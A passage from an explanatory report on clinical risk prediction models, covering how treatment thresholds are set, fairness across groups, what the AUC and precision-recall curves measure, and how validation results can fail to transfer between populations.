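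The other people in the dataset also affect the F1 threshold. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the rule flags a case with a probability of 10% if no other case in the batch has a higher one. If all the others have a probability of 50%, the threshold rises to about 33% and the same case is no longer flagged. Of the 32 performance measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, only F1 failed both of their criteria. It can give wrong probabilities a better score than correct ones, and it mixes statistical performance with usefulness without properly weighing the consequences of errors.

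A threshold can also be set to reach a fixed sensitivity, such as finding at least 90% of cancers. Van Calster and colleagues object that the same sensitivity can require very different thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the model's specificity, though they acknowledge that the approach seems reasonable at first. In the invented population, 90% sensitivity means flagging more than half of all adults and accepting 54 false positives per true positive at the threshold. Among people with prediabetes, an equally discriminating model would reach 90% sensitivity at a threshold of about 12%, where there are between 7 and 8 false positives per true positive.

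### The rules applied to a boosted model

*Screening Signals of Reference-Defined Metabolic Syndrome Using HbA1c and LDL Cholesterol* (Demir, 2026) reports results for several of these rules. Its gradient-boosted model detects existing metabolic syndrome, a combination of problems such as a large waist, high blood pressure and raised blood sugar. The model has an AUC of 0.81. The test set contained 5,370 records, about half from people with the syndrome.

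| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity | 40.0% | 90% | 55% | 267 | 1,208 |
| Software default | 50.0% | 82% | 64% | 475 | 960 |
| 80% specificity | 63.4% | 59% | 80% | 1,102 | 525 |
| 90% specificity | 66.6% | 40% | 91% | 1,623 | 246 |

Lowering the threshold from 50% to 40% found 208 more cases and added 248 false positives. This is worthwhile if a flag leads only to a fuller assessment, as Demir intended. Raising the threshold from 63.4% to 66.6% avoided 279 false positives but missed another 521 cases, which would make sense only if an unnecessary assessment did more harm than a missed case.

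These figures would not hold in ordinary screening. The dataset has nearly equal numbers of people with and without the syndrome because of how Demir assembled it, and Demir warns against reading that proportion as the true prevalence. Where the syndrome is rarer, each extra case found would come with more false positives.

### Cutoffs based on capacity

A service with a fixed number of places can rank people by predicted risk and take them from the top. Ravaut and colleagues defined their high-risk group this way, as the top 1% of the Ontario population. This works even if the predicted probabilities are wrong, as long as the ranking is good.

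There is a good practical case for giving limited places to the people at highest risk. Suppose a prevention programme has 5,000 places for the invented population. If the service fills them at random from the 9,320 people above the 10% threshold, it reaches about 880 future cases. If it takes the 5,000 people at highest risk, it reaches 1,150.

A threshold set by capacity doesn't take into account who would benefit. Taking the top 5% sets the threshold at 14%, so people with a risk of 12% go unflagged even if acting on their risk would do more good than harm. If funding doubled the number of places to 10,000, the threshold would fall to about 9%, and the same people would be labelled "high risk" although their risk had not changed. The rule can also flag too many people. In a population with an incidence of 1%, the top 5% includes people with a risk of 3.5%, among whom there are about 27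 false positives for each true positive. A label such as "top 5%" obscures the decision about how much screening to fund, because it seems to describe only the patients.

Working out the clinical threshold first shows the size of the shortage. If 10% is the right threshold for the hypothetical population, 4,320 people who should get a place cannot have one. The health service can then decide whether to add places, offer a cheaper alternative or accept the shortage.

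*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) gives formulas for how much of a model's benefit remains when capacity is limited. In one example, an intensive care unit has only three free beds. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit. A false positive then does more harm because it takes a bed from surgery, so the threshold for using a converted bed has to be higher.

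### Thresholds in guidelines

Guideline committees have done the most work on thresholds for statins. In England, the 2025 quality standard from NICE, *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification*, keeps the threshold for drug treatment at a ten-year risk of 10%. Doctors can also consider a statin below 10% if the patient prefers to take one or if the calculator may have underestimated the risk. Pulse reports NICE's estimates of how many people avoid heart disease or a stroke for every 1,000 who take a statin for ten years:

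| Ten-year risk | Would have an event without a statin | Avoid it by taking one | People treated per event avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 25 |
| 20% | 200 | 70 | 14 |

At a risk of 10%, 900 of the 1,000 people take the drug without needing it, 60 have an event despite it, and 40 avoid an event because of it. There are therefore nine false positives for each true positive, and more than 22 for each person who benefits.

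American thresholds are lower. Under the 2026 guideline from the main US heart associations, doctors can consider cholesterol-lowering treatment at a ten-year risk of 3% to 5% and should consider it at 5% to 10%, after a discussion with the patient, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know*. The guideline extract in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) explains why. In trials, the benefit of statins exceeded the potential harm once the event rate reached 3% over ten years. The guideline also adopted a new risk calculator, PREVENT, whose estimates are 40% to 50% lower than the old calculator's, so a 3% threshold on PREVENT selects about as many adults as a 5% threshold did before.

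Much of the apparent reduction therefore corrects for the old calculator's higher estimates. Someone it put at 5% would now get an estimate of about 2.5% to 3%. In their guide to the new equations, Khan and Eaton describe them as more accurate and contemporary. A threshold set for one model can't simply be applied to another that gives the same people different probabilities. The British and American percentages aren't directly comparable either, because QRISK3 counts some events, such as angina, that PREVENT's estimate leaves out.

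The time horizon of a risk threshold matters as much as the percentage. Nearly 25 million more American adults qualify for a statin under the new guideline than under the previous one, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026). The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low 10-year risk but a raised 30-year risk.

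Expert bodies can disagree even when they have much the same evidence. Wynants and colleagues, writing in 2019, recount that American cardiologists lowered the statin threshold in 2013 and that the US Preventive Services Task Force then chose a higher one. They also cite detailed analyses that found the threshold still too low. Convenience can also influence the choice of threshold. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* argues that memorable, round cutoffs can harm patients whose values lie between the cutoff and the best threshold.

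The best-known cutoffs for diabetes apply to blood results, age and weight, so there are fewer established thresholds for predicted probabilities. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses a threshold of 1.5% for offering a diabetes test, based on an earlier analysis of when patients typically benefit. At that threshold, there are about 66 false positives for each true positive, compared with nine for a statin at 10%. The difference could be because a blood test is less of a burden than a statin, although the 1.5% is the probability that a patient already has diabetes.

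### Who should choose, and how to ask them

Wynants and colleagues say that building a model, validating it and setting its threshold are separate tasks. Developers know the data but have no special authority to judge how bad an unnecessary prescription is. They can report results for a range of thresholds and let patients and the people responsible for their care choose one. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors' judgements tend to differ from patients' and that patients' views ultimately matter more. If money is part of the decision, they recommend counting costs to society as a whole, including time off work.

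Reliable figures for B and H are rare, but the threshold depends only on their ratio. One way to estimate it is to ask clinicians or patients the most false positives they would accept for each true positive. An answer of 16 gives a threshold of 1/17, or about 6%. The question needs careful wording, because people may think of the average ratio among everyone flagged rather than the ratio at the threshold, which would make the threshold too high.

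Asking clinicians for the lowest and highest thresholds they consider reasonable gives a range. Van Calster and colleagues report that discussions with clinicians from several countries gave a range of 5% to 40% for using ADNEX to decide on advanced surgery. A clinician who uses the 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer treated, compared with 1.5 at 40%. Validating the model at a single threshold would therefore be relevant to only some of the clinicians.

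Individual patients can also set their own thresholds if the doctor tells them their risk. People with risks of 9% and 11% are in nearly the same position, but a 10% threshold puts them in different groups. When there is time to talk, the probability is more useful than a label of high or low risk. A common threshold is more practical in an emergency, or when a service sends thousands of invitations automatically.

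### Why the threshold comes before the test

A developer who tries many thresholds on the test data and reports the best one will usually overstate how well the model works. That threshold did best partly by luck, and a different one would do best on another sample. The problem is worst when there are few cases. If a test set contains 40 future cases and the chosen threshold catches 36 of them, the reported sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 77% to 96%. Even that interval does not account for the threshold having been chosen on the same data.

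Demir chose the 40% threshold on the development data, using predictions for patients left out of each round of training, and then applied it unchanged to the test set. The target was 90% sensitivity, and sensitivity on the test set was 90.1%. However, the test set came from the same hospital as the development data, so this result shows only that the threshold was stable there.

Wynants and colleagues warn against settling on a final threshold before anyone has thoroughly checked the model's performance. Developers can heed this warning and still follow the advice above if they fix a range of thresholds on clinical grounds before testing and report the results across it. A health service can later choose a threshold within that range to suit its own patients and resources.

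### One threshold for groups with different incidence

Suppose the invented population consists of two groups of 50,000 people. Within five years, 2% of one group and 6% of the other develop the disease, for a total of 4,000 cases. The model is calibrated and has an AUC of 0.80 in both groups. The first two rows of the table show the results of applying a 10% threshold to everyone. The last two show the results of using separate thresholds, chosen to give both groups the same sensitivity while finding the same total number of cases as the single threshold.

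| Group | Threshold | True positives | False positives | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% incidence | 10% | 200 | 1,070 | 20% | 98% | 16% |
| 6% incidence | 10% | 1,650 | 6,790 | 55% | 86% | 20% |
| 2% incidence | 4.4% | 460 | 4,920 | 46% | 90% | 9% |
| 6% incidence | 12.6% | 1,390 | 4,720 | 46% | 90% | 23% |

With a common threshold of 10% risk, the model misses 80% of future cases in the lower-incidence group and 45% in the higher-incidence group. The model treats people with the same risk identically, even though this difference looks unfair. Fewer people in the lower-incidence group have a risk above 10%, so a larger share of its cases occur among people whose risk was low.

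Separate thresholds for the two groups equalise sensitivity and specificity, but they widen the gap in PPV and add about 1,780 false positives without finding more cases overall. In the lower-incidence group, the lower threshold adds about 15 false positives for each extra case found, whereas a 10% threshold implies that at most nine are acceptable. In the other group, the higher threshold avoids only eight false positives for each extra case missed. If the nine-to-one limit is right for everyone, both changes do more harm than good.

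When groups differ in how common the outcome is and prediction is imperfect, no choice of thresholds can give them equal predictive values and equal rates of both false positives and false negatives. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states this general result, which *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) helped to establish.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show the same trade-off in survey data from about 18,000 Americans. With a single threshold of 1.5%, their model would recommend a diabetes test for 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. Of those with diabetes, it would miss less than 0.1% of Asian patients and 1.7% of white patients. To miss 0.7% in both groups, the model would need a threshold of 2.5% for Asian patients and 0.9% for white patients. Some Asian patients who would benefit from a test would then go without one,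 and some white patients would have a test that was not worth the trouble.

A common threshold is fair in this sense only if the probabilities are accurate in every group. Without race and ethnicity, the team's model underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for white patients. For example, it estimated a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5, when the true figure for similar patients was close to 2%. Because of such underestimates, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a worthwhile test.

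Pfohl and colleagues tested the argument for a common threshold on models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. Training methods designed to equalise performance between groups typically brought no group more benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. But their conclusion assumes that the outcome is recorded equally well in every group, that the clinic has room for everyone above the threshold, and that B and H are the same for everyone. Diagnosis codes often fail the first assumption. The third fails if, for instance, a drug is more dangerous for people with poor kidney function, who then need a higher threshold.

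If a clinic cannot treat everyone above the best clinical threshold, raising the threshold equally for all groups produces the most total benefit. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) considers separate thresholds instead, with the one for the worst-served group kept closer to the clinical threshold. That group gains, but total benefit may fall. The paper proposes plotting the combinations of thresholds for which no other combination is better for both total benefit and the worst-served group, so that the people who run the service can see how much total benefit they would give up to help that group.

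## What the area under the curve measures and what it leaves out

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, so a model with a high AUC can still produce flags that do more harm than good.

### Counting pairs

In a group of six people, two go on to develop the disease. A model gives the two future cases probabilities of 0.30 and 0.08, and the four non-cases 0.20, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02. There are 2 × 4 = 8 ways to pair a future case with a non-case. The case at 0.30 scores higher than all four non-cases. The case at 0.08 scores higher than three non-cases but lower than the one at 0.20. The model therefore orders 7 of the 8 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. A tie would count as half a pair.

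The curve is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every possible threshold. For these six people, the threshold starts above all the scores and drops past one person at a time. Each future case moves the curve up by a half, and each non-case moves it right by a quarter. The curve goes up to 50%, right to 25%, up to 100% and then right to the end. The area below it is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875, the same as the share of pairs ranked correctly.

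Dividing every score by ten gives the cases 0.030 and 0.008, and the non-cases 0.020, 0.006, 0.005 and 0.002. The order is the same, so the AUC is still 0.875. But a 10% threshold, which used to flag one future case and one non-case, now flags nobody. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about ADNEX, an ovarian tumour model with an AUC of 0.91. If its probabilities were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but doctors following the model would advise even women at extremely high risk of cancer against advanced surgery.

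The AUC also doesn't depend on how common the disease is. If each non-case in the original scores is replaced by ten non-cases with the same score, the model orders 70 of 80 pairs correctly, so the AUC is still 0.875. At the 10% threshold, however, it now flags one future case and ten non-cases, so the PPV drops from 50% to 9%.

An AUC contains no information about calibration, the incidence of the disease, the threshold a service will use, or the harm caused by a false positive or a missed case.

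### Two models with the same AUC

Even as a measure of ranking, the AUC is an average over the whole curve, and a screening service uses only one part of it. Suppose a second model for the invented population also has an AUC of 0.80, but it gives some future cases clearly higher scores and others much the same scores as people who stay well. In the calculation, the scores of future cases are spread 1.5 times as widely as those of non-cases, and their average is 1.52 standard deviations above the non-case average instead of 1.19.

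| Share of non-cases flagged | False positives | Future cases found, first model | Future cases found, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 960 | 510 | 1,180 |
| 8% | 7,680 | 1,640 | 2,120 |
| 30% | 28,800 | 2,990 | 2,980 |
| 50% | 48,000 | 3,530 | 3,380 |
| 70% | 67,200 | 3,830 | 3,650 |

The two ROC curves cross where each model flags about 30% of non-cases. The second model is better to the left of that point. With 7,680 false positives, the number the first model produces at its 10% threshold, the second model finds 480 more future cases than the first. The first model is better to the right, which would matter to a service that wanted to rule out disease in the people at lowest risk and test everyone else.

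About four fifths of the first model's AUC comes from the part of the curve to the right of the crossing, where a service would be flagging more than 30% of the people who stay well, which few prevention programmes could do. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any one mistake between neighbours in the ranking raises the AUC by the same amount, wherever the mistake is. In the invented population, which has 4,000 × 96,000 = 384 million pairs, correcting the order of two neighbours near the 10% threshold raises the AUC by one part in 384 million. Correcting the order of two neighbours whose risk is far below any reasonable threshold raises it by the same amount, although it changes nothing for either person.

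### The Ontario diabetes model

Ravaut and colleagues tested the 2021 Ontario model on 236,506 people whose data were not used to train it. The model had an AUC of 0.803 on their 927,230 quarterly records, which had three-month target windows in 2016. Of these records, 1,967 were followed by a diabetes diagnosis within the window.

The University of Toronto's *Researchers use AI to predict risk of developing type 2 diabetes* described the model as "about 80 per cent accurate" in determining who will develop the disease, which misreads the AUC. The AUC means that the model would rank a record that led to a diagnosis above one that did not about 80% of the time. A rule that flagged nobody would be 99.8% accurate on this test set.

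Ravaut and colleagues also plotted precision and recall, which are other names for PPV and sensitivity, to show how the model performed among the people at highest risk. The top 5% of the ranking contains about 46,360 records, so even if it included all 1,967 diagnoses, precision would be only 4.2%. The last two columns of the next table are estimates that assume the scores follow the same normal distributions as in the first model for the invented population.

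| Records flagged | Number | Highest possible precision | Estimated precision | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9,270 | 21% | 2.7% | 13% |
| Top 5% | 46,360 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 32% |

These figures make the model look worse than it is because the target window is so short. Someone flagged in all four quarters and diagnosed in one counts as one true positive and three false positives. If the same people filled the top 5% every quarter, about 5% of them would have been diagnosed during the year.

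The calibration plot shows that the model overestimated risk for the people it ranked highest, an error the AUC cannot show. Ravaut and colleagues divided the test records into 20 equal groups by predicted risk. Predicted and observed risk agreed well except in the highest group, the top 5%, who are the people a screening service would be most likely to flag. The model also slightly overestimated risk for people who had used health services most.

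These errors matter less for the model's intended purpose. A planner needs to know roughly where diabetes will be concentrated, and the model was well calibrated by sex, immigration status and neighbourhood deprivation. The 5% of people at highest predicted risk accounted for 26% of the cost of diabetes. Two members of the team, Rosella and Harish (2022), argue in *Machine Learning Applied to Routinely Collected Health Administrative Data* that developers should state whether a model is meant for managing a health system or for treating patients. They consider calibration particularly important for planning, since overestimated risk can direct resources to the wrong place. Someone who used the Ontario model to advise individual patients would rely on its probabilities where they were least accurate.

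An earlier model from the same group had almost the same AUC but a very different PPV. In *Diabetes Mellitus Forecasting Using Population Health Data in Ontario, Canada*, Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues (2019) assembled a dataset in which 53% of people developed diabetes and the rest were controls with the same distribution of age and sex. Their XGBoost model, predicting one year ahead, had an AUC of 0.803. At a threshold of 50%, it had a sensitivity of 70.5%, a specificity of 74.4% and a PPV of 75.7%. At the later test set's incidence of 0.2%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 0.6%.

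Results for the top-risk group are much more informative with counts. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* describes a boosted model that predicts type 2 diabetes within five years in patients with mental illness. Its AUC was 0.84. Flagging the top 3% of predictions gave a PPV of 18% and a sensitivity of 31%. Flagging the top 5% raised the sensitivity to 42% and lowered the PPV to 15%, with 414 true positives and 2,387 false positives. A clinic could use these figures, but not the AUC alone, to judge whether it had enough staff for the follow-up.

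### How a wide age range raises the AUC

The people in the Ontario data ranged from young children to people in their nineties. Diabetes is much more common among older people, so a model can order many of the pairs correctly just by ranking older people above younger ones. Ravaut and colleagues reported the number of records and diagnoses in each ten-year age band, which is enough to calculate the AUC of a model that uses only the age band.

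| Test records included | AUC of age band alone |
|---|---|
| All ages | 0.73 |
| 20 and over | 0.66 |
| 40 to 69 | 0.56 |

Across all ages, the age band alone raises the AUC from 0.50 to 0.73, and the full model raises it to 0.80. Nearly a quarter of the test records belonged to people under 20, who had only 40 of the 1,967 diagnoses. The AUC therefore includes many easy comparisons, such as a 55-year-old who develops diabetes against a healthy child, that no clinic needs help with. If the model ranked every adult case above every child who stayed well, its AUC among adults alone would be about 0.75.

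A model can reach a respectable AUC without distinguishing between people of the same age. Suppose half of the invented population is young, with an incidence of 1%, and half is old, with an incidence of 7%, which again gives 4,000 cases. A model that gives everyone the average risk for their age group is perfectly calibrated and has an AUC of 0.70. But it gives all 50,000 older people the same score, so a service with 5,000 places for older people could do no better with the model than by choosing among them at random.

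Age is a real risk factor, and a model should use it. But the AUC should come from the same comparisons that the service has to make. A model that ranks older people above younger ones is useful to a programme open to all ages. If a programme invites only people in their fifties, they are already close in age, so the model needs to rank them by something other than age.

Age alone can match the AUC of an elaborate model. *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone* (Wald, Simmonds and Morris, 2011) compared screening by age with screening by age and other risk factors, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, in a simulated population of 500,000 people aged 0 to 89. According to Queen Mary University of London's *age alone should be used to screen for heart attacks and strokes*, a cutoff at 55 detected 84% of cases, with a false-positive rate of 24%. Treated as a model with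 only two scores, this rule has an AUC of (1 + 0.84 − 0.24) / 2 = 0.80. Wald and his colleagues saw the result as a reason to drop the expensive measurements and offer preventive treatment by age. It is also a reason to be cautious about the AUC, because a simulated population that includes infants has many non-cases that are easy to identify.

Matching cases and controls on age prevents a model from using age to separate them, and its remaining predictive power can be small. In *How Deep is the Signal?*, Raviez, Wang and Delaney (2026) predicted colorectal cancer from London general practice records, excluding the 12 months before diagnosis. They compared 1,008 cases with 9,582 controls of the same sex and nearly the same age. XGBoost reached an AUC of at most 0.589, and a neural network did no better. The team notes that matching removes two of the strongest predictors, so these AUCs can't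 be compared with those of models tested on a general population. The 0.589 measures how much the medical codes add for people of the same age and sex.

Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026), in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening*, examined a model that detects existing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) from voice recordings. The team that collected the recordings had reported an AUC of 0.82 for a boosted model, with age among its most influential inputs. In the full dataset, Kafentzis and Arvaniti found that a simple function of age did as well as their best model. When they drew groups in which patients and controls had similar ages, age alone scored 0.51, and models that included it scored between 0.53 and 0.68. Models that used only the voice still reached 0.72, so the recordings seemed to contain information beyond age. However, with 68 participants, the 95% interval for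 that score ran from 0.55 to 0.86.

Results from the 2019 Ontario model also suggest that age contributed a lot to the 2021 model's AUC. With controls matched on age and sex, the 2019 model's AUC fell as the prediction horizon lengthened, though it stayed above 0.70 for up to six years. The 2021 model, tested on people of all ages, had an AUC of 0.80 at five years. The two models differed in other ways, including the length of history they used, so matching may not explain the whole gap.

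A pooled AUC can also hide groups in which the model ranks people badly. In the 2019 data, the AUC was 0.74 for people in their twenties and 0.82 for those in their forties and fifties. *ROC Analysis with Covariate Adjustment Using Neural Network Models* (2025), which used physical activity to predict death, found AUCs of about 0.58 to 0.62 in early adulthood and up to 0.79 at older ages. In *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional*, Ren, Győrffy-Kerekes and colleagues (2026) argue that a single AUC for a cohort cannot rule out the possibility that the model ranks some kinds of patient well and others no better than chance. Their method calculates an AUC around each patient, giving more weight to pairs of people who resemble that patient.

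A simpler remedy is to report the AUC separately by age group. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) tests a health score from wearable devices separately in people under 50 and those 50 or older, because age alone predicts risk so strongly. Narrower age bands would be better, since people in the older group can differ in age by decades, but each band needs enough cases for a stable estimate.

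### The dispute over precision-recall curves

Many machine-learning researchers consider the AUC misleading for rare outcomes. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the false-positive rate divides the false positives by all the non-cases, so the rate can be low even when there are many false positives. At the 10% threshold in the invented population, for example, a false-positive rate of 8% amounts to 7,680 people, or 82% of everyone flagged.

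The usual alternative is the precision-recall curve, which plots PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. The area under it is roughly the average of the PPVs at each case's place in the ranking. In the six-person example, the cases rank first and third, where the PPVs are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average is 0.83. If there are ten times as many non-cases, ten of them rank above the second case, the PPV there drops to 2/12, and the area falls to 0.58. The AUC is 0.875 in both examples.

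Proponents of the area under the precision-recall curve see this sensitivity to incidence as its main advantage, because the area falls when false positives begin to outnumber true ones. Van Calster and colleagues see it as a defect in a measure of discrimination. They do not consider the AUC misleading, since it measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases and was not meant to include the costs of errors. They think its critics confuse the rarity of an outcome with the consequences of predicting it wrongly. They also object that the precision-recall curve does not directly account for true negatives, who matter in medicine because they are correctly spared a test or treatment.

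The two areas can rank the same results in opposite orders. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* (2026) reports both areas for boosted models that predict the onset of high blood pressure.

| Group | Developed high blood pressure | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men without diabetes | 9.4% | 0.770 | 0.313 |
| Men with diabetes | 47.3% | 0.681 | 0.653 |

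Average precision, a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, is twice as high for men with diabetes as for men without, even though the model ranks men with diabetes less accurately. A model that ranked people at random would score about 0.47 for men with diabetes and 0.09 for men without. The model scores less than 1.5 times that baseline for men with diabetes and more than three times the baseline for men without.

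The AUC can be statistically reliable for a rare outcome if the data contain enough events. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, using simulations based on 3.1 million mental health visits, where the outcome was self-harm or suicide within 90 days. The reliability of the AUC depended on the number of events rather than their rate, and its bias had practically disappeared by about 1,800 events in the training data. The Ontario model had 23,979. When the event rate rose from 0.46% to 1.84%, the AUC of a logistic regression stayed at about 0.87, while the PPV in the top 5% nearly quadrupled, from 4.7% to 18.1%. The AUC was a sound estimate of ranking at both rates, but it does not measure the share of flags that are correct.

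McDermott and colleagues show what the precision-recall area rewards instead. Both areas can be written as averages over the future cases:

AUC = 1 − average of F

Precision-recall area = 1 − (share of non-cases in the population) × average of (F / A)

Here F is the share of non-cases who score above a given future case, and A is the share of all people who score at least as high as that case. A is small near the top of the ranking, so dividing by it makes mistakes there count for more. This weighting suits a service that can treat only the few people with the highest scores, but it is much less suitable when missing a case is the more serious error, because missed cases have low scores.

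Giving more weight to the top of the ranking can also favour groups in which the disease is more common, since more of their members have high scores. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly adjusted the ranking to improve either the AUC or the area under the precision-recall curve. Improving the AUC helped both groups about equally, while improving the precision-recall area mainly helped the group with the higher rate. In one version, it made the ranking within the other group worse. They also tested XGBoost models on four public datasets, and found the expected pattern where the groups' rates differed greatly but mixed results where the rates were similar.

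Partial AUC, another proposed alternative, counts only the part of the ROC curve where sensitivity or specificity is acceptable, so it can distinguish the two models whose curves cross. If the service accepts a false-positive rate of at most 10%, the average sensitivity over that range is about 30% for the first model and 44% for the second.

Van Calster and colleagues object to these limits for the same reason they object to setting a threshold by a fixed sensitivity. The resulting partial AUC is also hard to interpret. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but when the curve was restricted to sensitivities of at least 80%, its partial AUC was 0.14 out of a maximum of 0.20.

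Some critics of the AUC also reject the area under the precision-recall curve. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) instead sets a limit on the share of flags that may be false and seeks the highest sensitivity within that limit. This is closer to the decision a clinic faces, but choosing the limit still requires a judgement about harm and benefit.

The two sides agree that a model with a high AUC can produce thousands of false positives but disagree about whether a summary of ranking should reflect that. Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger case, because the precision-recall area averages over thresholds that no service would use, just as the AUC does, and can't be compared between populations with different incidence. The critics are still right that readers can't tell from an AUC alone how many people a model will wrongly flag. The published version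 of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), recommends reporting the AUC with a calibration plot, a plot of the probabilities given to cases and non-cases, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs true positives against false positives at the chosen threshold.

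## Why a validation result may not hold in another population

Validation compares a model's predictions with what happened to a group of people. The result depends on who those people were, how their data were recorded and the period in which they were followed. In a service elsewhere, the same model may have a different AUC and different calibration, and may flag a different number of people.

### What each kind of validation can detect

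The weakest way to validate a model is to test it on the same people whose data trained it. The resulting estimate, called apparent performance, can be far too high. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) drew repeated samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients and fitted models to predict death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten that were noise. The AUC was 0.815 when the model was fitted to all the patients. In small samples, the apparent AUC ranged from 0.7 to nearly 1.

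Internal validation estimates how much of a model's apparent performance comes from overfitting. Random splits and cross-validation test the model on people left out of its training. The bootstrap draws a new sample of the same size from the original data, in which the same person can appear more than once. Researchers build a model on this sample and measure how much better it performs on that sample than on the original data. After several hundred repeats, they subtract the average gap from the apparent performance. For example, an apparent AUC of 0.85 with an average gap of 0.04 becomes 0.81.

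| Validation | Who is in the test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (random split, cross-validation, bootstrap) | People from the same dataset | Overfitting | Quirks shared by the whole dataset |
| Temporal | Later patients at the same sites | Changes over time | Problems at other sites |
| Internal-external | Each site in turn, left out of training | Differences between those sites | Problems at sites unlike them |
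| External | People from another place or setting | Failure to transfer there | Failure elsewhere or later |

Collins and colleagues advise against randomly splitting a dataset into development and test sets in most cases. Splitting a small dataset leaves too few people in both sets, and a model developed on a very large one will show little overfitting to detect. Researchers can also repeat the split until they get a score they like. Collins and colleagues prefer the bootstrap or cross-validation, or internal-external validation when the data come from several sites. In internal-external validation, each site is left out in turn and used to test a model developed on the others. When one team did this by region for a COVID-19 model, using 74,944 patients in nine UK regions, the AUC in the omitted region was always between 0.75 and 0.77.

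Internal validation cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout the dataset. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUC of 0.78 after a random split. The AUC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in similar patients, and to 0.52 when they also matched on details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Most of the network's apparent performance came from information about the patient and the hospital, which could be related to fractures differently at another site.

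### How test scores become inflated

A test is fair only if the test data had no influence on the model. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model, all with a true AUC of 0.75, on 100 people, 24 of them cases. Chance moves each measured AUC by about 0.06 in either direction. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.86 on average. Versions of one model tend to make similar errors, so the best score would be inflated by less than this. With 4,000 cases and 96,000 non-cases, the inflation would be less than 0.01.

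Choosing inputs on the full dataset before cross-validation causes the same problem, because the test patients' data has already influenced the choice. Nested cross-validation avoids this by making all such choices within each training portion and using the remaining patients only for the final score.

Leakage can also occur when the same person has several records. Suppose each person has four similar records with the same label, and a team randomly assigns 80% of all records to training. For any record in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of that person's other three records is in the training set (1 − 0.2³). Deep trees can then identify the person by an unusual combination of age, postcode and prescriptions, and reproduce the label. If the model identifies 30% of the people who will develop the disease this way and ranks them above everyone who will not, a true AUC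 of 0.80 is measured as 0.86. The gain would disappear at a new hospital, where none of the patients have records in the training set.

The remedy is to assign people, not records, to the two sides, as the Ontario diabetes team did.

### What changes between populations

Even a fair test can give a different result in another population. The next table shows the effect of four changes to the model for the invented population, with the threshold kept at 10%. The figures are per 100,000 people and use the same normal distributions as before.

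| Change | AUC | Calibration | People flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | Good | 9,320 | 18% |
| Odds of disease halve for reasons outside the model | About 0.80 | Predicted risks about twice the true ones | 9,320 | 10% |
| Service sees only people with a risk of 4% or more | 0.69 | Good | 31,300 | 18% |
| Laboratory readings run high, raising all scores by 0.25 standard deviations | 0.80 | Predicted risks too high | 13,700 | 15% |
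| Random measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.5 | 0.77 | Predictions too extreme | 11,500 | 15% |

**Incidence.** People with the same recorded characteristics may fall ill less often in one place than another, perhaps because of differences in diet or earlier treatment that the model does not include. If everyone's odds halve, the incidence drops from 4% to about 2.1%, but the model flags the same 9,320 people because its inputs are unchanged. Someone given a risk of 10% now has a true risk of 5.3%, and about 930 of those flagged develop the disease instead of 1,640. If the odds doubled, the model would still flag the same people and would miss many others whose risk had risen above 10%.

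**Patient mix.** A clinic that sees only people with a risk of 4% or more has patients who resemble one another, so they are harder to rank. The AUC falls to 0.69 even though every predicted probability is still correct. The share flagged rises from 9% to 31% because these people are at higher risk. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in clinical trial data. Adjusting for the narrower range of patients raised the median to 0.68, so the patient mix explained about a third of the drop.

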